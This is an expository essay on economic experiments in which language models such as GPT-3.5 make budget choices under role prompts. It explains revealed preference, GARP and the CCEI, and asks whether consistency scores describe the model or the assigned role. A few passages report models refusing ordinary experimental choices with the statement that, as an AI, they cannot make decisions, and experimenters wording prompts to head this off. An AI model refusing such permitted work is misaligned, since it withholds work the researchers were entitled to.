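# Economic role prompts and what consistent choice under them measures in language models

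## Role prompts, budget tasks and the score for consistent choice

A role prompt tells a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a doctor, an elderly woman or an investor. Some economists use these prompts in experiments where the model takes the place of a human subject. One of their standard experiments is the budget task, in which the model repeatedly divides a fixed budget between two goods as their prices change. The experimenters then check the answers for contradictions. If they find none, a single stable set of preferences could have produced every answer, and economists call the chooser rational. Rational in this sense means only that the choices are consistent, so foolish or cruel preferences can also pass the check.

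In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker. The model divided sets of 25 budgets with almost no contradictions between its choices. It may have had something like steady preferences of its own, or it may equally have reproduced the way a human decision maker is supposed to behave in an economics experiment. Both would produce the same score, so the score alone cannot show which explanation is right.

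### How a chat model takes on a role

A program that queries a chat model sends it a list of messages, each with a label. The system message comes first and sets how the model should behave throughout the conversation. User messages contain the questions. Assistant messages normally contain the model's own earlier replies, though an experimenter can also write one and insert it. Chen and colleagues used all three labels. Their system message began "I want you to act as a human decision maker", an assistant message described the task, and user messages asked some comprehension questions and then presented the budgets. Programmers also call these labels "roles", which can be confusing because a role prompt can appear under more than one of them. When instructions conflict, the developer's training is meant to settle which one applies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company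 wants its models to behave, contains a "chain of command" for this purpose.

A language model with no role prompt still speaks as a default character, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of text, and to do that well it has to learn how many different people, real and fictional, tend to speak and act. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. On this account, the later training refines one of the many characters the model can already produce, and an ordinary user is talking to that character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

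There is good evidence that models have a trained default character, the Assistant, and that prompts can move them away from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and ran them on three models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The prompts shifted the models into other characters, though sometimes only partly. Given a role close to the default, such as lawyer or researcher, the models typically took on the work but still identified themselves as AI. A "rational investor" is probably closer to the lawyer than to the ghost, so a model given that role in an economic experiment may still make budget choices partly as the Assistant.

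The default character also sometimes refuses to make choices. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve published experiments in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, and the invalid answers they found included a model's statement that, as an AI, it was not capable of making decisions on its own. A role prompt is one way to avoid such refusals. Their own baseline used no persona in the system message, although it did describe a hypothetical payment. This comes close to measuring default choices, the ones a model makes when the prompt assigns no role or objective, though even these reflect a character produced by training.

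### Three kinds of role prompt

Role prompts differ in how much they tell the model about choosing, and a high score means something different in each case.

A persona label names a kind of person without specifying how to split a budget. Chen and colleagues swapped "human decision maker" for "female decision maker", "young child decision maker" and several others. Wang and colleagues also used occupations, with prompts such as "I want you to act as a mathematician". These labels carry associations, such as a mathematician presumably being good at arithmetic. If a label changes the choices, the change has to come from what the model has learned about such people. The plain "human decision maker" is also a persona label, but the same system message tells the model to look for "solutions that you like most", which asks for a preference without specifying one.

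A rationality instruction states the standard that the experiment is testing. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave language models questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases, and began the prompt by asking the model to "think of yourself as a rational investor who makes decisions" by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They then counted an answer to their questions about preferences as rational if an expected-utility maximizer would have given it. A good result under this prompt mostly shows that the model can recognize the theory and apply it. That may be useful to someone who wants a financial tool, but it is weak evidence of what the model would prefer without the instruction. For contrast, Bini and colleagues also tried "a real-world retail investor", which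 is a persona label.

An assigned preference goes further and supplies the goal itself. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, treat a model as a simulated person, *homo silicus*, to whom the experimenter gives tastes and beliefs. In one experiment, a player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another player, and the prompt comes very close to stating the first player's utility function in words. One version reads "You only care about fairness between players". Two others make the player care only about the total payoff, or only about its own.

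Real prompts mix these kinds. "Rational investor" names both an occupation and a standard. Bini and colleagues also tested a longer version that walks the model through the expected-utility calculation in four steps. One step prescribes a utility function that is concave everywhere, which means each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. This amounts to telling the model to dislike risk, so the prompt assigns a preference as well as guiding the model's reasoning.

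### The budget task and revealed preference

In Chen and colleagues' version, the chooser has 100 points in every round. In one set of rounds, the chooser divides them between two assets, only one of which will pay out, with a 50% chance for each. A point might return 0.80 dollars in the first asset and 0.20 in the second. These returns act as prices, since a dollar from the first asset costs 1.25 points and a dollar from the second costs 5. Other sets replace the assets with money today and money in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The exchange rates change at random from round to round, and 25 rounds produce one score.

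No single round has a right answer, so a chooser who puts everything into tomatoes has made no mistake. Mistakes show up only when rounds are compared, using the idea of revealed preference. If a shopper takes one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the shopper has shown that they consider the first at least as good. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, the inference is stronger, because the shopper could have bought it and had points left over for more.

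A small example shows how a contradiction arises. The chooser has a budget of 100 points in each round. In one round the prices are (1, 2), meaning the first good costs 1 point a unit and the second costs 2. The chooser takes 20 units of the first good and 40 of the second, which uses the whole budget (20 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 100). In another round the prices are (2, 1), and the chooser takes (40, 20), again spending exactly 100 points.

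At prices (1, 2), the chooser took (20, 40), although (40, 20) would have cost 40 + 40 = 80 and left 20 points unspent. At prices (2, 1), the chooser took (40, 20), although (20, 40) would also have cost 80. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other. As long as more is better than less, no ranking of bundles fits both rounds.

The general rule needs a little notation, which Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out compactly. Write $x^t$ for the bundle chosen in round $t$ and $p^t$ for the prices in that round, so that $p^t \cdot x^t$ is the amount spent. Then $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^s$ when

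$$p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t,$$

and strictly so when the left side is smaller. Direct comparisons link into chains: if $x^t$ beats $x^s$ and $x^s$ beats $x^r$, then $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $x^r$ even if no round compared the two. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, GARP for short, forbids a chain from contradicting itself:

$$\text{if } x^t \text{ is revealed preferred to } x^s, \text{ then } p^s \cdot x^t \ge p^s \cdot x^s.$$

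In words, if one bundle ranks at or above another, it must not have been strictly cheaper in the round where the chooser took the other. The example breaks this rule because $p^2 \cdot x^1$ is 80 and $p^2 \cdot x^2$ is 100. GARP matters to economists because Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy it exactly when a chooser maximizing some well-behaved utility function could have made them all.

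### From pass or fail to a score

GARP is strict. One slip in 25 rounds fails it, whether the slip involves half the budget or a rounding error. Afriat proposed a graded measure in the early 1970s, the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI, which is the score that most of these experiments report. It counts a passed-over bundle as affordable only if the bundle would have fitted into a shrunken budget, a fraction $e$ of the real one:

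$$p^t \cdot x^s \le e \, (p^t \cdot x^t).$$

A smaller $e$ leaves fewer comparisons, and so fewer contradictions among them. The CCEI is the largest $e$ at which no contradictions remain. Strictly, it is the supremum of such values, because there may be no largest one, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way.

In the two-budget example, when $e$ is 0.90, the shrunken budget is 90 points and the passed-over bundle costs 80, so the contradiction remains. It also remains at 0.81. At 0.80, the passed-over bundle costs the entire shrunken budget in both rounds, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.80.

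The worst contradiction in the set determines the CCEI, so adding 23 consistent rounds to these two could not raise the score above 0.80. A score of 1 means that the choices satisfy GARP, with one exception. If a bundle the chooser passed over costs exactly as much as the chosen one, shrinking the budget by any amount removes the comparison, so the CCEI can equal 1 even though GARP fails. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero when prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chooser spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on its own round.

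What does 0.80 mean, though? The usual gloss is that the chooser wasted 20% of the budget. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste needs a yardstick, some level of well-being that the chooser could have reached for less, and that utility cannot supply it, because no utility function fits the choices in the first place. One could instead measure the money that a trader would make by buying each bundle in the round where it was cheap and selling it to the chooser in the round where the chooser paid full price. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) gives the formula for this "money pump":

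$$p^1 \cdot (x^1 - x^2) + p^2 \cdot (x^2 - x^1).$$

In the example above, that is 20 + 20 = 40 points out of 200 spent, or 20%, which matches the gloss only because the numbers are symmetrical. Echenique constructs another pair of choices that also scores 0.80, but there the same bundles could have been bought for 35% less. The two percentages differ because breaking one link is enough to remove a contradiction, so the CCEI reflects only the smaller of the two savings.

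Echenique does accept the reading that, at a score of 0.80, there is some utility function under which the chooser could never have reached a better bundle while spending 20% less. The score therefore measures how far the choices are from fitting any utility function at all. It doesn't identify which one, and Andrews points out that many different utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices.

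### Why the score needs a random chooser

A score near 1 is impressive only if it would have been hard to get by accident. Some sets of budgets cannot reveal inconsistent choices. For example, if the prices are (1, 1) in one round and (2, 2) in the next, everything affordable in the second round was affordable in the first, so a chooser who spends the whole budget cannot contradict itself.

The economist Stephen Bronars proposed the standard check in 1987. It replaces the subject with simulated choosers who pick a point uniformly at random along each budget line, and counts how many of them violate GARP. With the two budgets in the example, a random chooser violates GARP only if it spends less than a third of its points on the cheaper good in both rounds. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. Eight in nine random choosers would get a perfect score, so a pass on these two budgets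 is almost no evidence that a subject isn't choosing at random.

Chance does not explain the high scores with 25 budgets, which contain 300 pairs where a contradiction could turn up. When Chen and colleagues ran Bronars's test on their own budgets, 99.9% of the simulated choosers violated GARP. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 random choosers over 25 rounds and found that they scored significantly lower than all four language models tested.

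The test could still be harder. With only two goods, comparing choices in pairs is enough to find any contradiction that a longer chain would reveal, so these experiments hardly test whether a model's preferences stay consistent across a long sequence of comparisons. Andrews suggests that richer settings would be a stricter test, and notes that data from language models are cheap enough to make them practical.

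A more serious limit is that Bronars's test rules out only random choice as an alternative explanation. Many mechanical rules pass GARP perfectly. We can apply a few rules to the same two budgets, letting the first good be money for the chooser and the second be money for another player.

| Rule | Bundle at prices (1, 2) | Bundle at prices (2, 1) | Cost of the other round's bundle, at (1, 2) and at (2, 1) | CCEI |
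|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 50 points on each good | (50, 25) | (25, 50) | 125 and 125 | 1 |
| Care only about own payoff | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | 50 and 200 | 1 |
| Care only about the total | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | 200 and 200 | 1 |
| Care only about equal payoffs | (33⅓, 33⅓) | (33⅓, 33⅓) | 100 and 100 | 1 |
| The chooser in the example | (20, 40) | (40, 20) | 80 and 80 | 0.80 |

The first four rules would score 1 on any set of budgets, because each maximizes one fixed function. The even split of points doesn't require looking at the prices. The three "care only" rules apply the preferences in Horton and colleagues' prompts to a budget task. A model that was given one of those sentences and obeyed it 25 times would get a perfect score, but this would only show that it follows instructions. A persona label contains no such rule, so consistency under a label is harder to attribute to instruction-following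 alone.

Roles can also lower the score. One role might always spend 80 of its 100 points on the second good, while another always spends 80 on the first. Each is perfectly consistent by itself. But if the former answers at prices (1, 2) and the latter at (2, 1), they choose the bundles (20, 40) and (40, 20), the contradictory pair from the example. Echenique builds inconsistent consumers in the same way, by alternating between two stable sets of tastes. A model that answered some rounds as the investor and others as its default Assistant could score lower for this reason even if both characters were stable. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

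## What the theory of consistent choice says about who is choosing

Fixing one role per batch, as Andrews advises, presupposes that somebody has already decided who the chooser is. The theorem behind the score gives no help with that decision. Sydney Afriat proved it in 1967 for any finite list of prices $p^t$ and purchases $x^t$, and Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, set it out as a list of conditions that either all hold or all fail. These are the ones that matter here:

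- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers $U^t$ and $\lambda^t > 0$, one of each per round, such that $U^s - U^t \le \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ for every pair of rounds.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the choices. In every round, it gives the chosen bundle at least as much utility as anything else the budget could buy.

It is easy to show that someone who maximizes the same utility function every time satisfies GARP. If they chose one bundle when they could afford another, the first has at least as much utility as the second. If the second was strictly cheaper, the first has more utility, because the leftover points could have bought something better than the second. A chain of choices that violated GARP would therefore require a bundle to have more utility than itself, which is impossible.

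The other direction is the surprising one, and the numbers in the middle condition do the work. Linear programming finds them from the prices and purchases alone, and they give a utility function directly:

$$U(x) = \min_t \{\, U^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \,\}.$$

Take a chooser who spends 50 points on each good, and so buys (50, 25) at prices (1, 2) and (25, 50) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 125 in the other round, so setting both $U$s to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Call the quantities of the two goods $x_A$ and $x_B$. Apart from a constant, the formula gives

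$$U = \min(x_A + 2x_B,\; 2x_A + x_B).$$

No affordable bundle in either round has a utility above 100, and both purchases have a utility of exactly 100, so the function rationalizes the choices. But an analyst built the function from four prices and four quantities, and the chooser may never have thought of anything like it.

### Many functions fit, and perhaps nobody wants anything

The function $x_A x_B$ fits the same two purchases, since maximizing that product always means spending half the budget on each good. But if the chooser gets a third budget of 100 points at prices (1, 4), maximizing the product predicts a purchase of (50, 12½), while maximizing the kinked function above predicts (100, 0). The first two rounds can't settle which prediction is right. At the new prices the old bundles would cost 150 and 225 points, so neither is affordable, and any split of the third budget would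 satisfy GARP alongside them.

Crawford and De Rock describe how each choice from a new budget tightens the bounds on the chooser's indifference curves (the sets of bundles the chooser ranks equally). The bounds identify a single curve only in the limit, as the budgets become completely dense. After twenty-five rounds, a family of utility functions still fits the choices, though it is probably much smaller than the family that fits after two.

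Choices can satisfy GARP without anybody wanting the goods. To train a forecasting model, *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) generates 50,000 artificial shoppers with 50 budgets each. A program splits each budget among three goods at random, redrawing until the shopper's history so far satisfies GARP. By Afriat's theorem, every history that passes this filter has a utility function that rationalizes it, so Aguiar and Kashaev call the shoppers utility-maximizing agents. That is correct in the theorem's sense, but the choices came only from random draws and the filter.

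They then tested the forecasts on 154 real people who had faced 50 budgets over three goods in an earlier laboratory experiment. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870, even though these people presumably wanted their money. The comparison shows that a high score is only loosely tied to having wants, although nobody thinks a language model chooses by running this filter.

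### Three rules with the same perfect score

Even when a chooser has preferences, the score doesn't show what they are. Three of the rules already shown to score 1 produce very different investments. The table applies them to the round in which a point returns 0.80 dollars in one asset and 0.20 in the other.

| Rule | Utility function | Points in each asset | Dollars if the first asset pays, or the second |
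|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything in the better-paying asset | $x_A + x_B$ (linear) | 100 and 0 | 80 or 0 |
| Equalize the two payoffs | $\min(x_A, x_B)$ (Leontief) | 20 and 80 | 16 or 16 |
| Split the points evenly | $x_A x_B$ (Cobb–Douglas) | 50 and 50 | 40 or 10 |

The all-in investor cares only about the average payoff and accepts an even chance of getting nothing. The equalizer gives up most of that average payoff to remove all risk. Both get a perfect score, although most people would probably want them to have different financial advisers.

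Chen and colleagues had to make a separate estimate to tell such choosers apart. For meat and tomatoes, they fitted the family

$$U = \left[\alpha x_A^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) x_B^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the first good and $\rho$, which is at most 1, describes how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other. With equal weights, $\rho = 1$ gives the all-in rule, values near 0 give the even split, and very negative values give equal quantities. A role prompt could therefore move a model from one end of this family to the other and leave its CCEI at 1 throughout. If a score stays flat while the roles change, that is no evidence that the preferences stayed put. The bundles, or estimates like $\rho$, have to be compared as well.

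### Two consistent roles, one inconsistent chooser

The pair that scored 0.80 combined answers from two roles, each of which spent 80 points on its favourite good. Let good A be meat and good B be vegetables. The table also shows what each role would have chosen in the other round.

| Role | Bundle at prices (1, 2) | Bundle at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable-loving | (20, 40) | (10, 80) |
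| Meat-loving | (80, 10) | (40, 20) |

The vegetable-lover and the meat-lover are both Cobb–Douglas choosers with unequal weights, so each row scores 1. The contradictory pair consists of the vegetable-lover's answer at (1, 2) and the meat-lover's at (2, 1). A researcher who attributes both answers to the model will find one inconsistent chooser, while grouping the same data by role gives two perfectly consistent ones.

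Consistency is a property of a set of choices that someone has attributed to one chooser. Economists can usually take that attribution for granted, because each laboratory subject is one person with a subject number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as a problem of translation and describes the classical theory as presuming a single agent who chooses across explicit budgets. A budget task supplies the budgets, but researchers still need to argue that a single agent is making the choices.

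Economists have met this problem with households. Spending surveys typically record what a family buys as a whole, though its members have their own tastes. Crawford and De Rock explain that the way members settle on joint purchases need not produce a consistent ranking, so the household may have no utility function even if every member has one. A GARP failure in pooled choices therefore doesn't show that the members are inconsistent. Conversely, the summed purchases of a whole society may satisfy GARP, in which case a "social" utility function exists, but it need have no connection with what any member wants. Passing GARP on pooled choices is thus weak evidence that they came from a single mind.

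Andrews's advice makes sense against this background. He wants to evaluate and train models, so he wants a test of the choices attributed to one decision maker. He is stricter about wording than about roles. If a model answers the same budget problem differently when an experimenter rephrases it, he counts the resulting violations against the model. But a role prompt is also just words placed before the problem. "You are a careful shopper" could be a new role or a slightly different way of asking. Andrews doesn't say where rephrasing ends and a new role begins, and I doubt that revealed preference theory could settle that.

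He also makes clear that coherence does not determine the objective. A study that follows his advice exactly tests whether each role is coherent but gives no evidence on whether the roles have anything in common.

### What a score below 1 can mean

Mixing roles doesn't reliably lower the score either. If the assignments in the table are swapped, so that the meat-lover answers at (1, 2) and the vegetable-lover at (2, 1), the bundles become (80, 10) and (10, 80). Each would have cost 170 points in the other round, so the choices don't conflict and the score is 1. They look like the choices of one sensible shopper who buys mostly whichever food is cheaper.

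Echenique points out that one agent can have less stable preferences than another and still look more rational by the CCEI. For example, if the two roles spend 90 points on their favourite good instead of 80, and the assignments stay swapped, their tastes are further apart but the score is still 1. The pair that spends 80 scores 0.80 in the original order. For this reason among others, Echenique objects to using the index to rank people by rationality, or to treating the difference between two scores as an amount of rationality.

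Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index. They start from spending instead of utility, and call a chooser cost-efficient if it reaches each round's level of utility as cheaply as the prices allow. On their reading, a score of 0.90 means that under some utility function the chooser overspent by no more than about 10% in any round, and that under every well-behaved utility function it could have saved about 10% in at least one round.

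Polisson and Quah also point out that a chooser can satisfy GARP and still miss a chance to save money by moving purchases between rounds. In their example, a shopper buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). This costs 10 in total, and swapping the purchases would cut it to 8, yet GARP holds. They see nothing wrong with that, since the expensive round might be a festival, when the shopper wants more food. I think the defence correctly explains what the number measures. But it still concerns the utility functions that could fit the data, and it assumes that the same shopper chose in every round.

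Dziewulski (2020) offers a more psychological account in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*. He proves that the index is equivalent to a measure of how different two options must be before the chooser can tell them apart. A low score then describes one chooser who has trouble distinguishing options. For a model given several roles, the same 0.80 could come from one such chooser or from two who distinguish options well but have opposite tastes. More careful reasoning might help in the first case but would not help in the second.

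### Tests that could separate the role from the model

The obvious experiment is to give several roles the same budgets and score the consistency of all their choices together. If the roles share one set of preferences, the pooled score should stay close to the scores of the separate roles. If each role has its own preferences, the pooled score should fall while the separate scores stay high. The experiment is most informative for prompts that don't specify tastes, such as "human decision maker" or "investor". If the prompt specifies a love of vegetables, a fall in the pooled score mostly shows that the model followed the prompt.

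Every role should answer every budget, because otherwise the way budgets happen to be assigned to roles can hide the conflict, as it did in the swapped pair. When the pool includes all four bundles from the table, the score is 0.80 regardless of their order. The pooled score should be compared with that of an equally large batch from a single role, because adding rounds can only lower a CCEI or leave it unchanged.

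Pooling the choices will miss small differences between roles in any case. With two mirror-image roles and these two budgets, the pooled choices contradict each other only if each role spends more than two-thirds of its points on its favourite good. If each role spent 70 points on its favourite instead of 80, the pooled score would be 0.95, which is easy to mistake for a little noise.

Methods for sorting human shoppers by preference apply fairly directly to language models. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, bound the smallest number of preference types that would perfectly rationalize a set of consumer data. The same method could be used on a model by treating each role as a consumer. If ten roles fit into one type, it would be hard to distinguish them by their preferences, whereas needing eight types would show that the roles clearly differ. One mistaken choice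 can force an extra type, so the count needs some allowance for error.

In *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, Seror (2025) repeatedly samples each person's choices, sorts people into groups whose pooled choices satisfy GARP, and records how often two people end up in the same group. In grocery data from 480 American households, the sampled choices of two households were compatible 99% of the time on average, but the figure fell to 37% when compatibility had to hold across whole groups. Comparing roles only in pairs could be just as misleading. Some of the group test's extra power comes from long chains of choices, so a study of roles would need at least three goods to get the full benefit.

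Another approach is to compare a role's choices with the model's default choices. For the reasons above, the comparison has to use the choices themselves and not only the scores. It also assumes that the model has a settled default, which may be optimistic. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 sets of one-off choices and on three games with a scripted partner. From each they estimated the weights in a utility function,

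$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E,$$

where $X$ is the model's own money, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ an environmental benefit. (They divide this by a constant and fix the overall size of the weights.) With no persona, all three models treated their own money and the partner's about equally in the one-off choices. In every game, $\theta_a$ was close to zero, so the models gave the partner's money almost no weight. A role could match the default in one setting and depart from it in the other.

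The strongest evidence about who is choosing would be a tendency that persists when the role calls for something else. Suppose a model splits its points evenly by default, and spends only 70 points on vegetables when its role calls for 80. If it also spends only 70 on meat in the meat-loving role, both roles have moved toward the default, even though each would still score 1 for consistency on its own.

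Abels and colleagues come close to running this test. They wrote 24 personas with different priorities, described in words, and estimated the weights again. The estimates followed the instructions closely overall, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but there were exceptions. In a game about a shared resource that players can exhaust, the persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.423, where following the instruction fully would give 1. With no persona, the models' environmental weight in that game was close to zero. In the one-off choices, where the default environmental weight was high, personas told to care only about money gave it an average weight of 0.626, compared with 0.984 in the games. In both cases, the estimated weights differed from the instructed ones in the direction of the default.

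These departures are partly systematic. Abels and colleagues predicted unseen choices better when they let the weights differ from the instructions, even after allowing for errors such as short-sighted planning. Some departures also recurred across games. But the task itself could push the default and the personas in the same direction. In the resource game, holding back can both raise a player's own earnings and protect the stock, so self-interest is harder to distinguish from concern for the stock. Each persona also had only one wording, so a recurring departure might come from how a model interprets it. Testing several wordings of each role would help, because a pull toward the default should persist when the wording changes, unlike a misreading.

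## The 2023 budget experiment with GPT-3.5 as a "human decision maker"

Chen and colleagues published their experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023 and presented it as the first study of GPT's economic rationality. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the scores no longer describe a current model, but Wang and colleagues reused the tasks and much of the prompt on newer models. In every condition of the original experiment, Chen and colleagues told the model to be some kind of decision maker, which limits what the scores can show about the model itself.

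### The prompt

Chen and colleagues used the system message to assign the role and ask for the "solutions that you like most". They also told the model that it had to respond in every round and that they would treat a missing answer as a random choice. They explain in a footnote that they wanted to stop the model from replying that an AI can't make decisions. Some runs still produced refusals, which they excluded from the analysis.

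Leaving out refusals is common practice, but they probably come from the default Assistant, so the scores here describe only the runs in which the model went along with the role. The share of invalid responses rose with temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's output. The main experiment used a temperature of 0. At 0.5, 4.7% of responses were invalid, and at 1, 9.8% were. The scores of the valid runs stayed about the same.

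The role also appears in the task description, which begins "In every round, the decision maker has 100 points", so deleting the first sentence of the system message would not have removed the role.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited a representative US sample of 347 people and gave them almost the same text as GPT-3.5, without the sentence about acting as a human. Each person received $6, and one in 30 received a bonus. For risk, time and social choices, the bonus depended on one of their decisions, while for food it was a fixed $50. The model's prompt did not mention payment.

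The tables below use the short names risk, time, social and food for the four domains described earlier. In each round, a point bought between 0.10 and 1 unit of each good, and at least 0.50 units of one of them. The model completed 100 runs of 25 rounds in each domain, or 10,000 choices in total. At a temperature of 0, these runs differed mainly in their random prices, so they are more like one subject tested 100 times than 100 subjects.

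Chen and colleagues sent the 25 questions "continuously, without interruption", and Wang and colleagues classify the study as putting all its questions in a single prompt. A model that answers a whole list at once can apply the same method to every question, which would make its answers more consistent whatever its role. However, Wang and colleagues found that this format lowered the scores of two small models.

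### The scores

The table gives the average CCEI in each domain. The last two columns come from variations in how the experimenters presented the budgets.

| Domain | People, standard wording | GPT-3.5, standard wording | GPT-3.5, reversed price wording | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
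| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the standard wording, the model scored higher than people in every domain, although people also scored high. The gap was wider in the share of perfect scores. Out of 100 runs, the model had 95 perfect scores for risk (compared with about 61% of people), 89 for time (about 79%), 81 for social choices (about 52%) and 92 for food (about 43%). Bronars's test, described earlier, makes chance an implausible explanation for the high scores.

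The model also responded to prices more reliably than people did. Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative amounts chosen. A correlation of −1 means that the chooser always shifts toward the good that has become cheaper. The model's average ranged from −0.951 to −0.992 across the domains, and people's from −0.673 to −0.826. So the model's high score did not come from always putting everything into the same good.

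One of their checks is close to the pooling test suggested above for comparing roles. They built composite subjects by drawing choices at random from the whole sample. At least 95% of the composites built from different people's choices violated GARP in every domain. For composites built from different GPT runs, the figure was 7.9% for risk, 8.5% for food and about 26% for time and social choices. The 100 runs therefore behaved almost like one chooser. But they all had the same role prompt, so this check doesn't show whether the model would have behaved like the same chooser under a different prompt.

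In the abstract, Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe the results as facts about the model, writing that "GPT's decisions are mostly rational". In a January 2025 column for general readers, Chen and Liu say that GPT has a higher tolerance for risk than people, more patience and more concern for others. Chen and colleagues are more careful in places in the paper, and at one point conclude only that language models "can act as if they are rational decision makers".

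The experiment tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it can't show whether successive generations of GPT became more rational. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) nevertheless cites it as evidence that they did. The word "emergence" in the study's title may invite that reading.

### The same budgets in different words

In the standard wording, one point might return 0.80 dollars. The reversed wording would give the same price as 1.25 points for one dollar. The affordable bundles are the same, so a chooser with stable preferences over dollars should choose the same bundle under both wordings.

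GPT-3.5's scores dropped in all four domains. In the risk domain, 34% of runs now scored below 0.9, and in the social domain 88% did. The social average was 0.698. Chen and colleagues report how far the model's standard scores exceeded those of random choosers, and subtracting these differences from the standard scores puts the average random chooser at about 0.72. With reversed prices, the model's choices between itself and a stranger were therefore no more consistent than random ones.

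Its response to prices mostly disappeared too. The correlation was −0.053 for risk and −0.116 for time. For social choices it was 0.267, so the model tended to choose relatively more of a payoff when it became more expensive. Only food choices still showed a clear response in the normal direction, at −0.499.

In the other variation, the model chose from a list of eleven bundles instead of dividing the points itself. Each option was just two amounts, such as 72 dollars and 2 dollars. The scores fell again, and the model chose the extreme options much more often. Wang and colleagues found no such fall in GPT-4o, a later model.

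Both changes lowered people's scores less than the model's. Across the four domains, reversed prices lowered people's average score by 0.027, and the eleven options lowered it by 0.009, a drop too small to distinguish from noise. Each change lowered the model's average by about 0.15. The limited menu can't explain much of the model's drop with eleven options, because people had the same menu.

The role prompt stayed the same throughout. If "human decision maker" had given the model stable preferences over dollars, those preferences should have stayed the same when the price was restated from 0.80 dollars a point to 1.25 points a dollar. The same is true of any preferences the model had of its own, so the result counts against both explanations of the high score.

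The model may have had such preferences but been unable to do the conversion. It made no conversion errors in the comprehension questions, which Chen and colleagues repeated 25 times. But it could write out its steps in those answers, while the budget task asked only for the number of points. Twenty-five conversions without written steps may have been too much for a 2023 model.

### Eight kinds of decision maker

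Chen and colleagues also varied the persona, replacing "human" with "female", "male", "young child", "elderly", "Asian" or "African American", or describing a decision maker with an elementary school or a college education. None of these personas significantly changed the scores, the response to prices or the estimated preferences.

Some of these null results are odd if the model was really playing the part. Most young children would rather have money today than in a month, but the estimated weight on money today was 0.505 for the young child and 0.504 for the elderly decision maker, where 0.5 means no preference.

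Scores in the human sample did differ between some demographic groups. Nonwhite participants, for example, scored 0.031 lower on average than white participants, after controlling for age, sex and education. Chen and colleagues find the model's uniformity somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that the quality of its decisions doesn't depend on the demographic group in the prompt. But they also suggest that developers' efforts to keep stereotypes out of the model's answers may have removed real differences between groups.

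A simpler possibility is that the model chose by a method that ignored the person's identity, in which case the labels could not have affected its choices. The labels also changed only the description of the decision maker and always kept the words "decision maker". The null result is therefore good evidence that the kind of person didn't matter in this task, but it doesn't show whether giving the model a role at all mattered.

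### One rule for four domains

The estimated preferences use the family of utility functions introduced earlier, which has a weight $\alpha$ and a curvature $\rho$. For risk, $\alpha$ is the weight on the better of the two outcomes. In the other domains, it is the weight on money today, the chooser's own payoff or meat. The last column shows how many of its 100 points the fitted model would spend on the good weighted by $\alpha$ when that good returns 0.80 and the other returns 0.20.

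| Domain | People: weight, curvature | GPT-3.5: weight, curvature | GPT-3.5: points on the good returning 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.618, 0.335 | 0.508, 0.488 | 80 |
| Time | 0.513, 0.981 | 0.504, 0.466 | 78 |
| Social | 0.735, 0.330 | 0.512, 0.520 | 83 |
| Food | 0.583, 0.386 | 0.501, 0.491 | 79 |

People treated money today and money in a month as almost interchangeable, but they gave their own payoff nearly three times the weight of a stranger's. The estimates for GPT-3.5 vary much less across types of choice than the estimates for people do. If the model's estimates describe preferences, it balanced its own money against a stranger's in almost the same way that it balanced ham against tomatoes.

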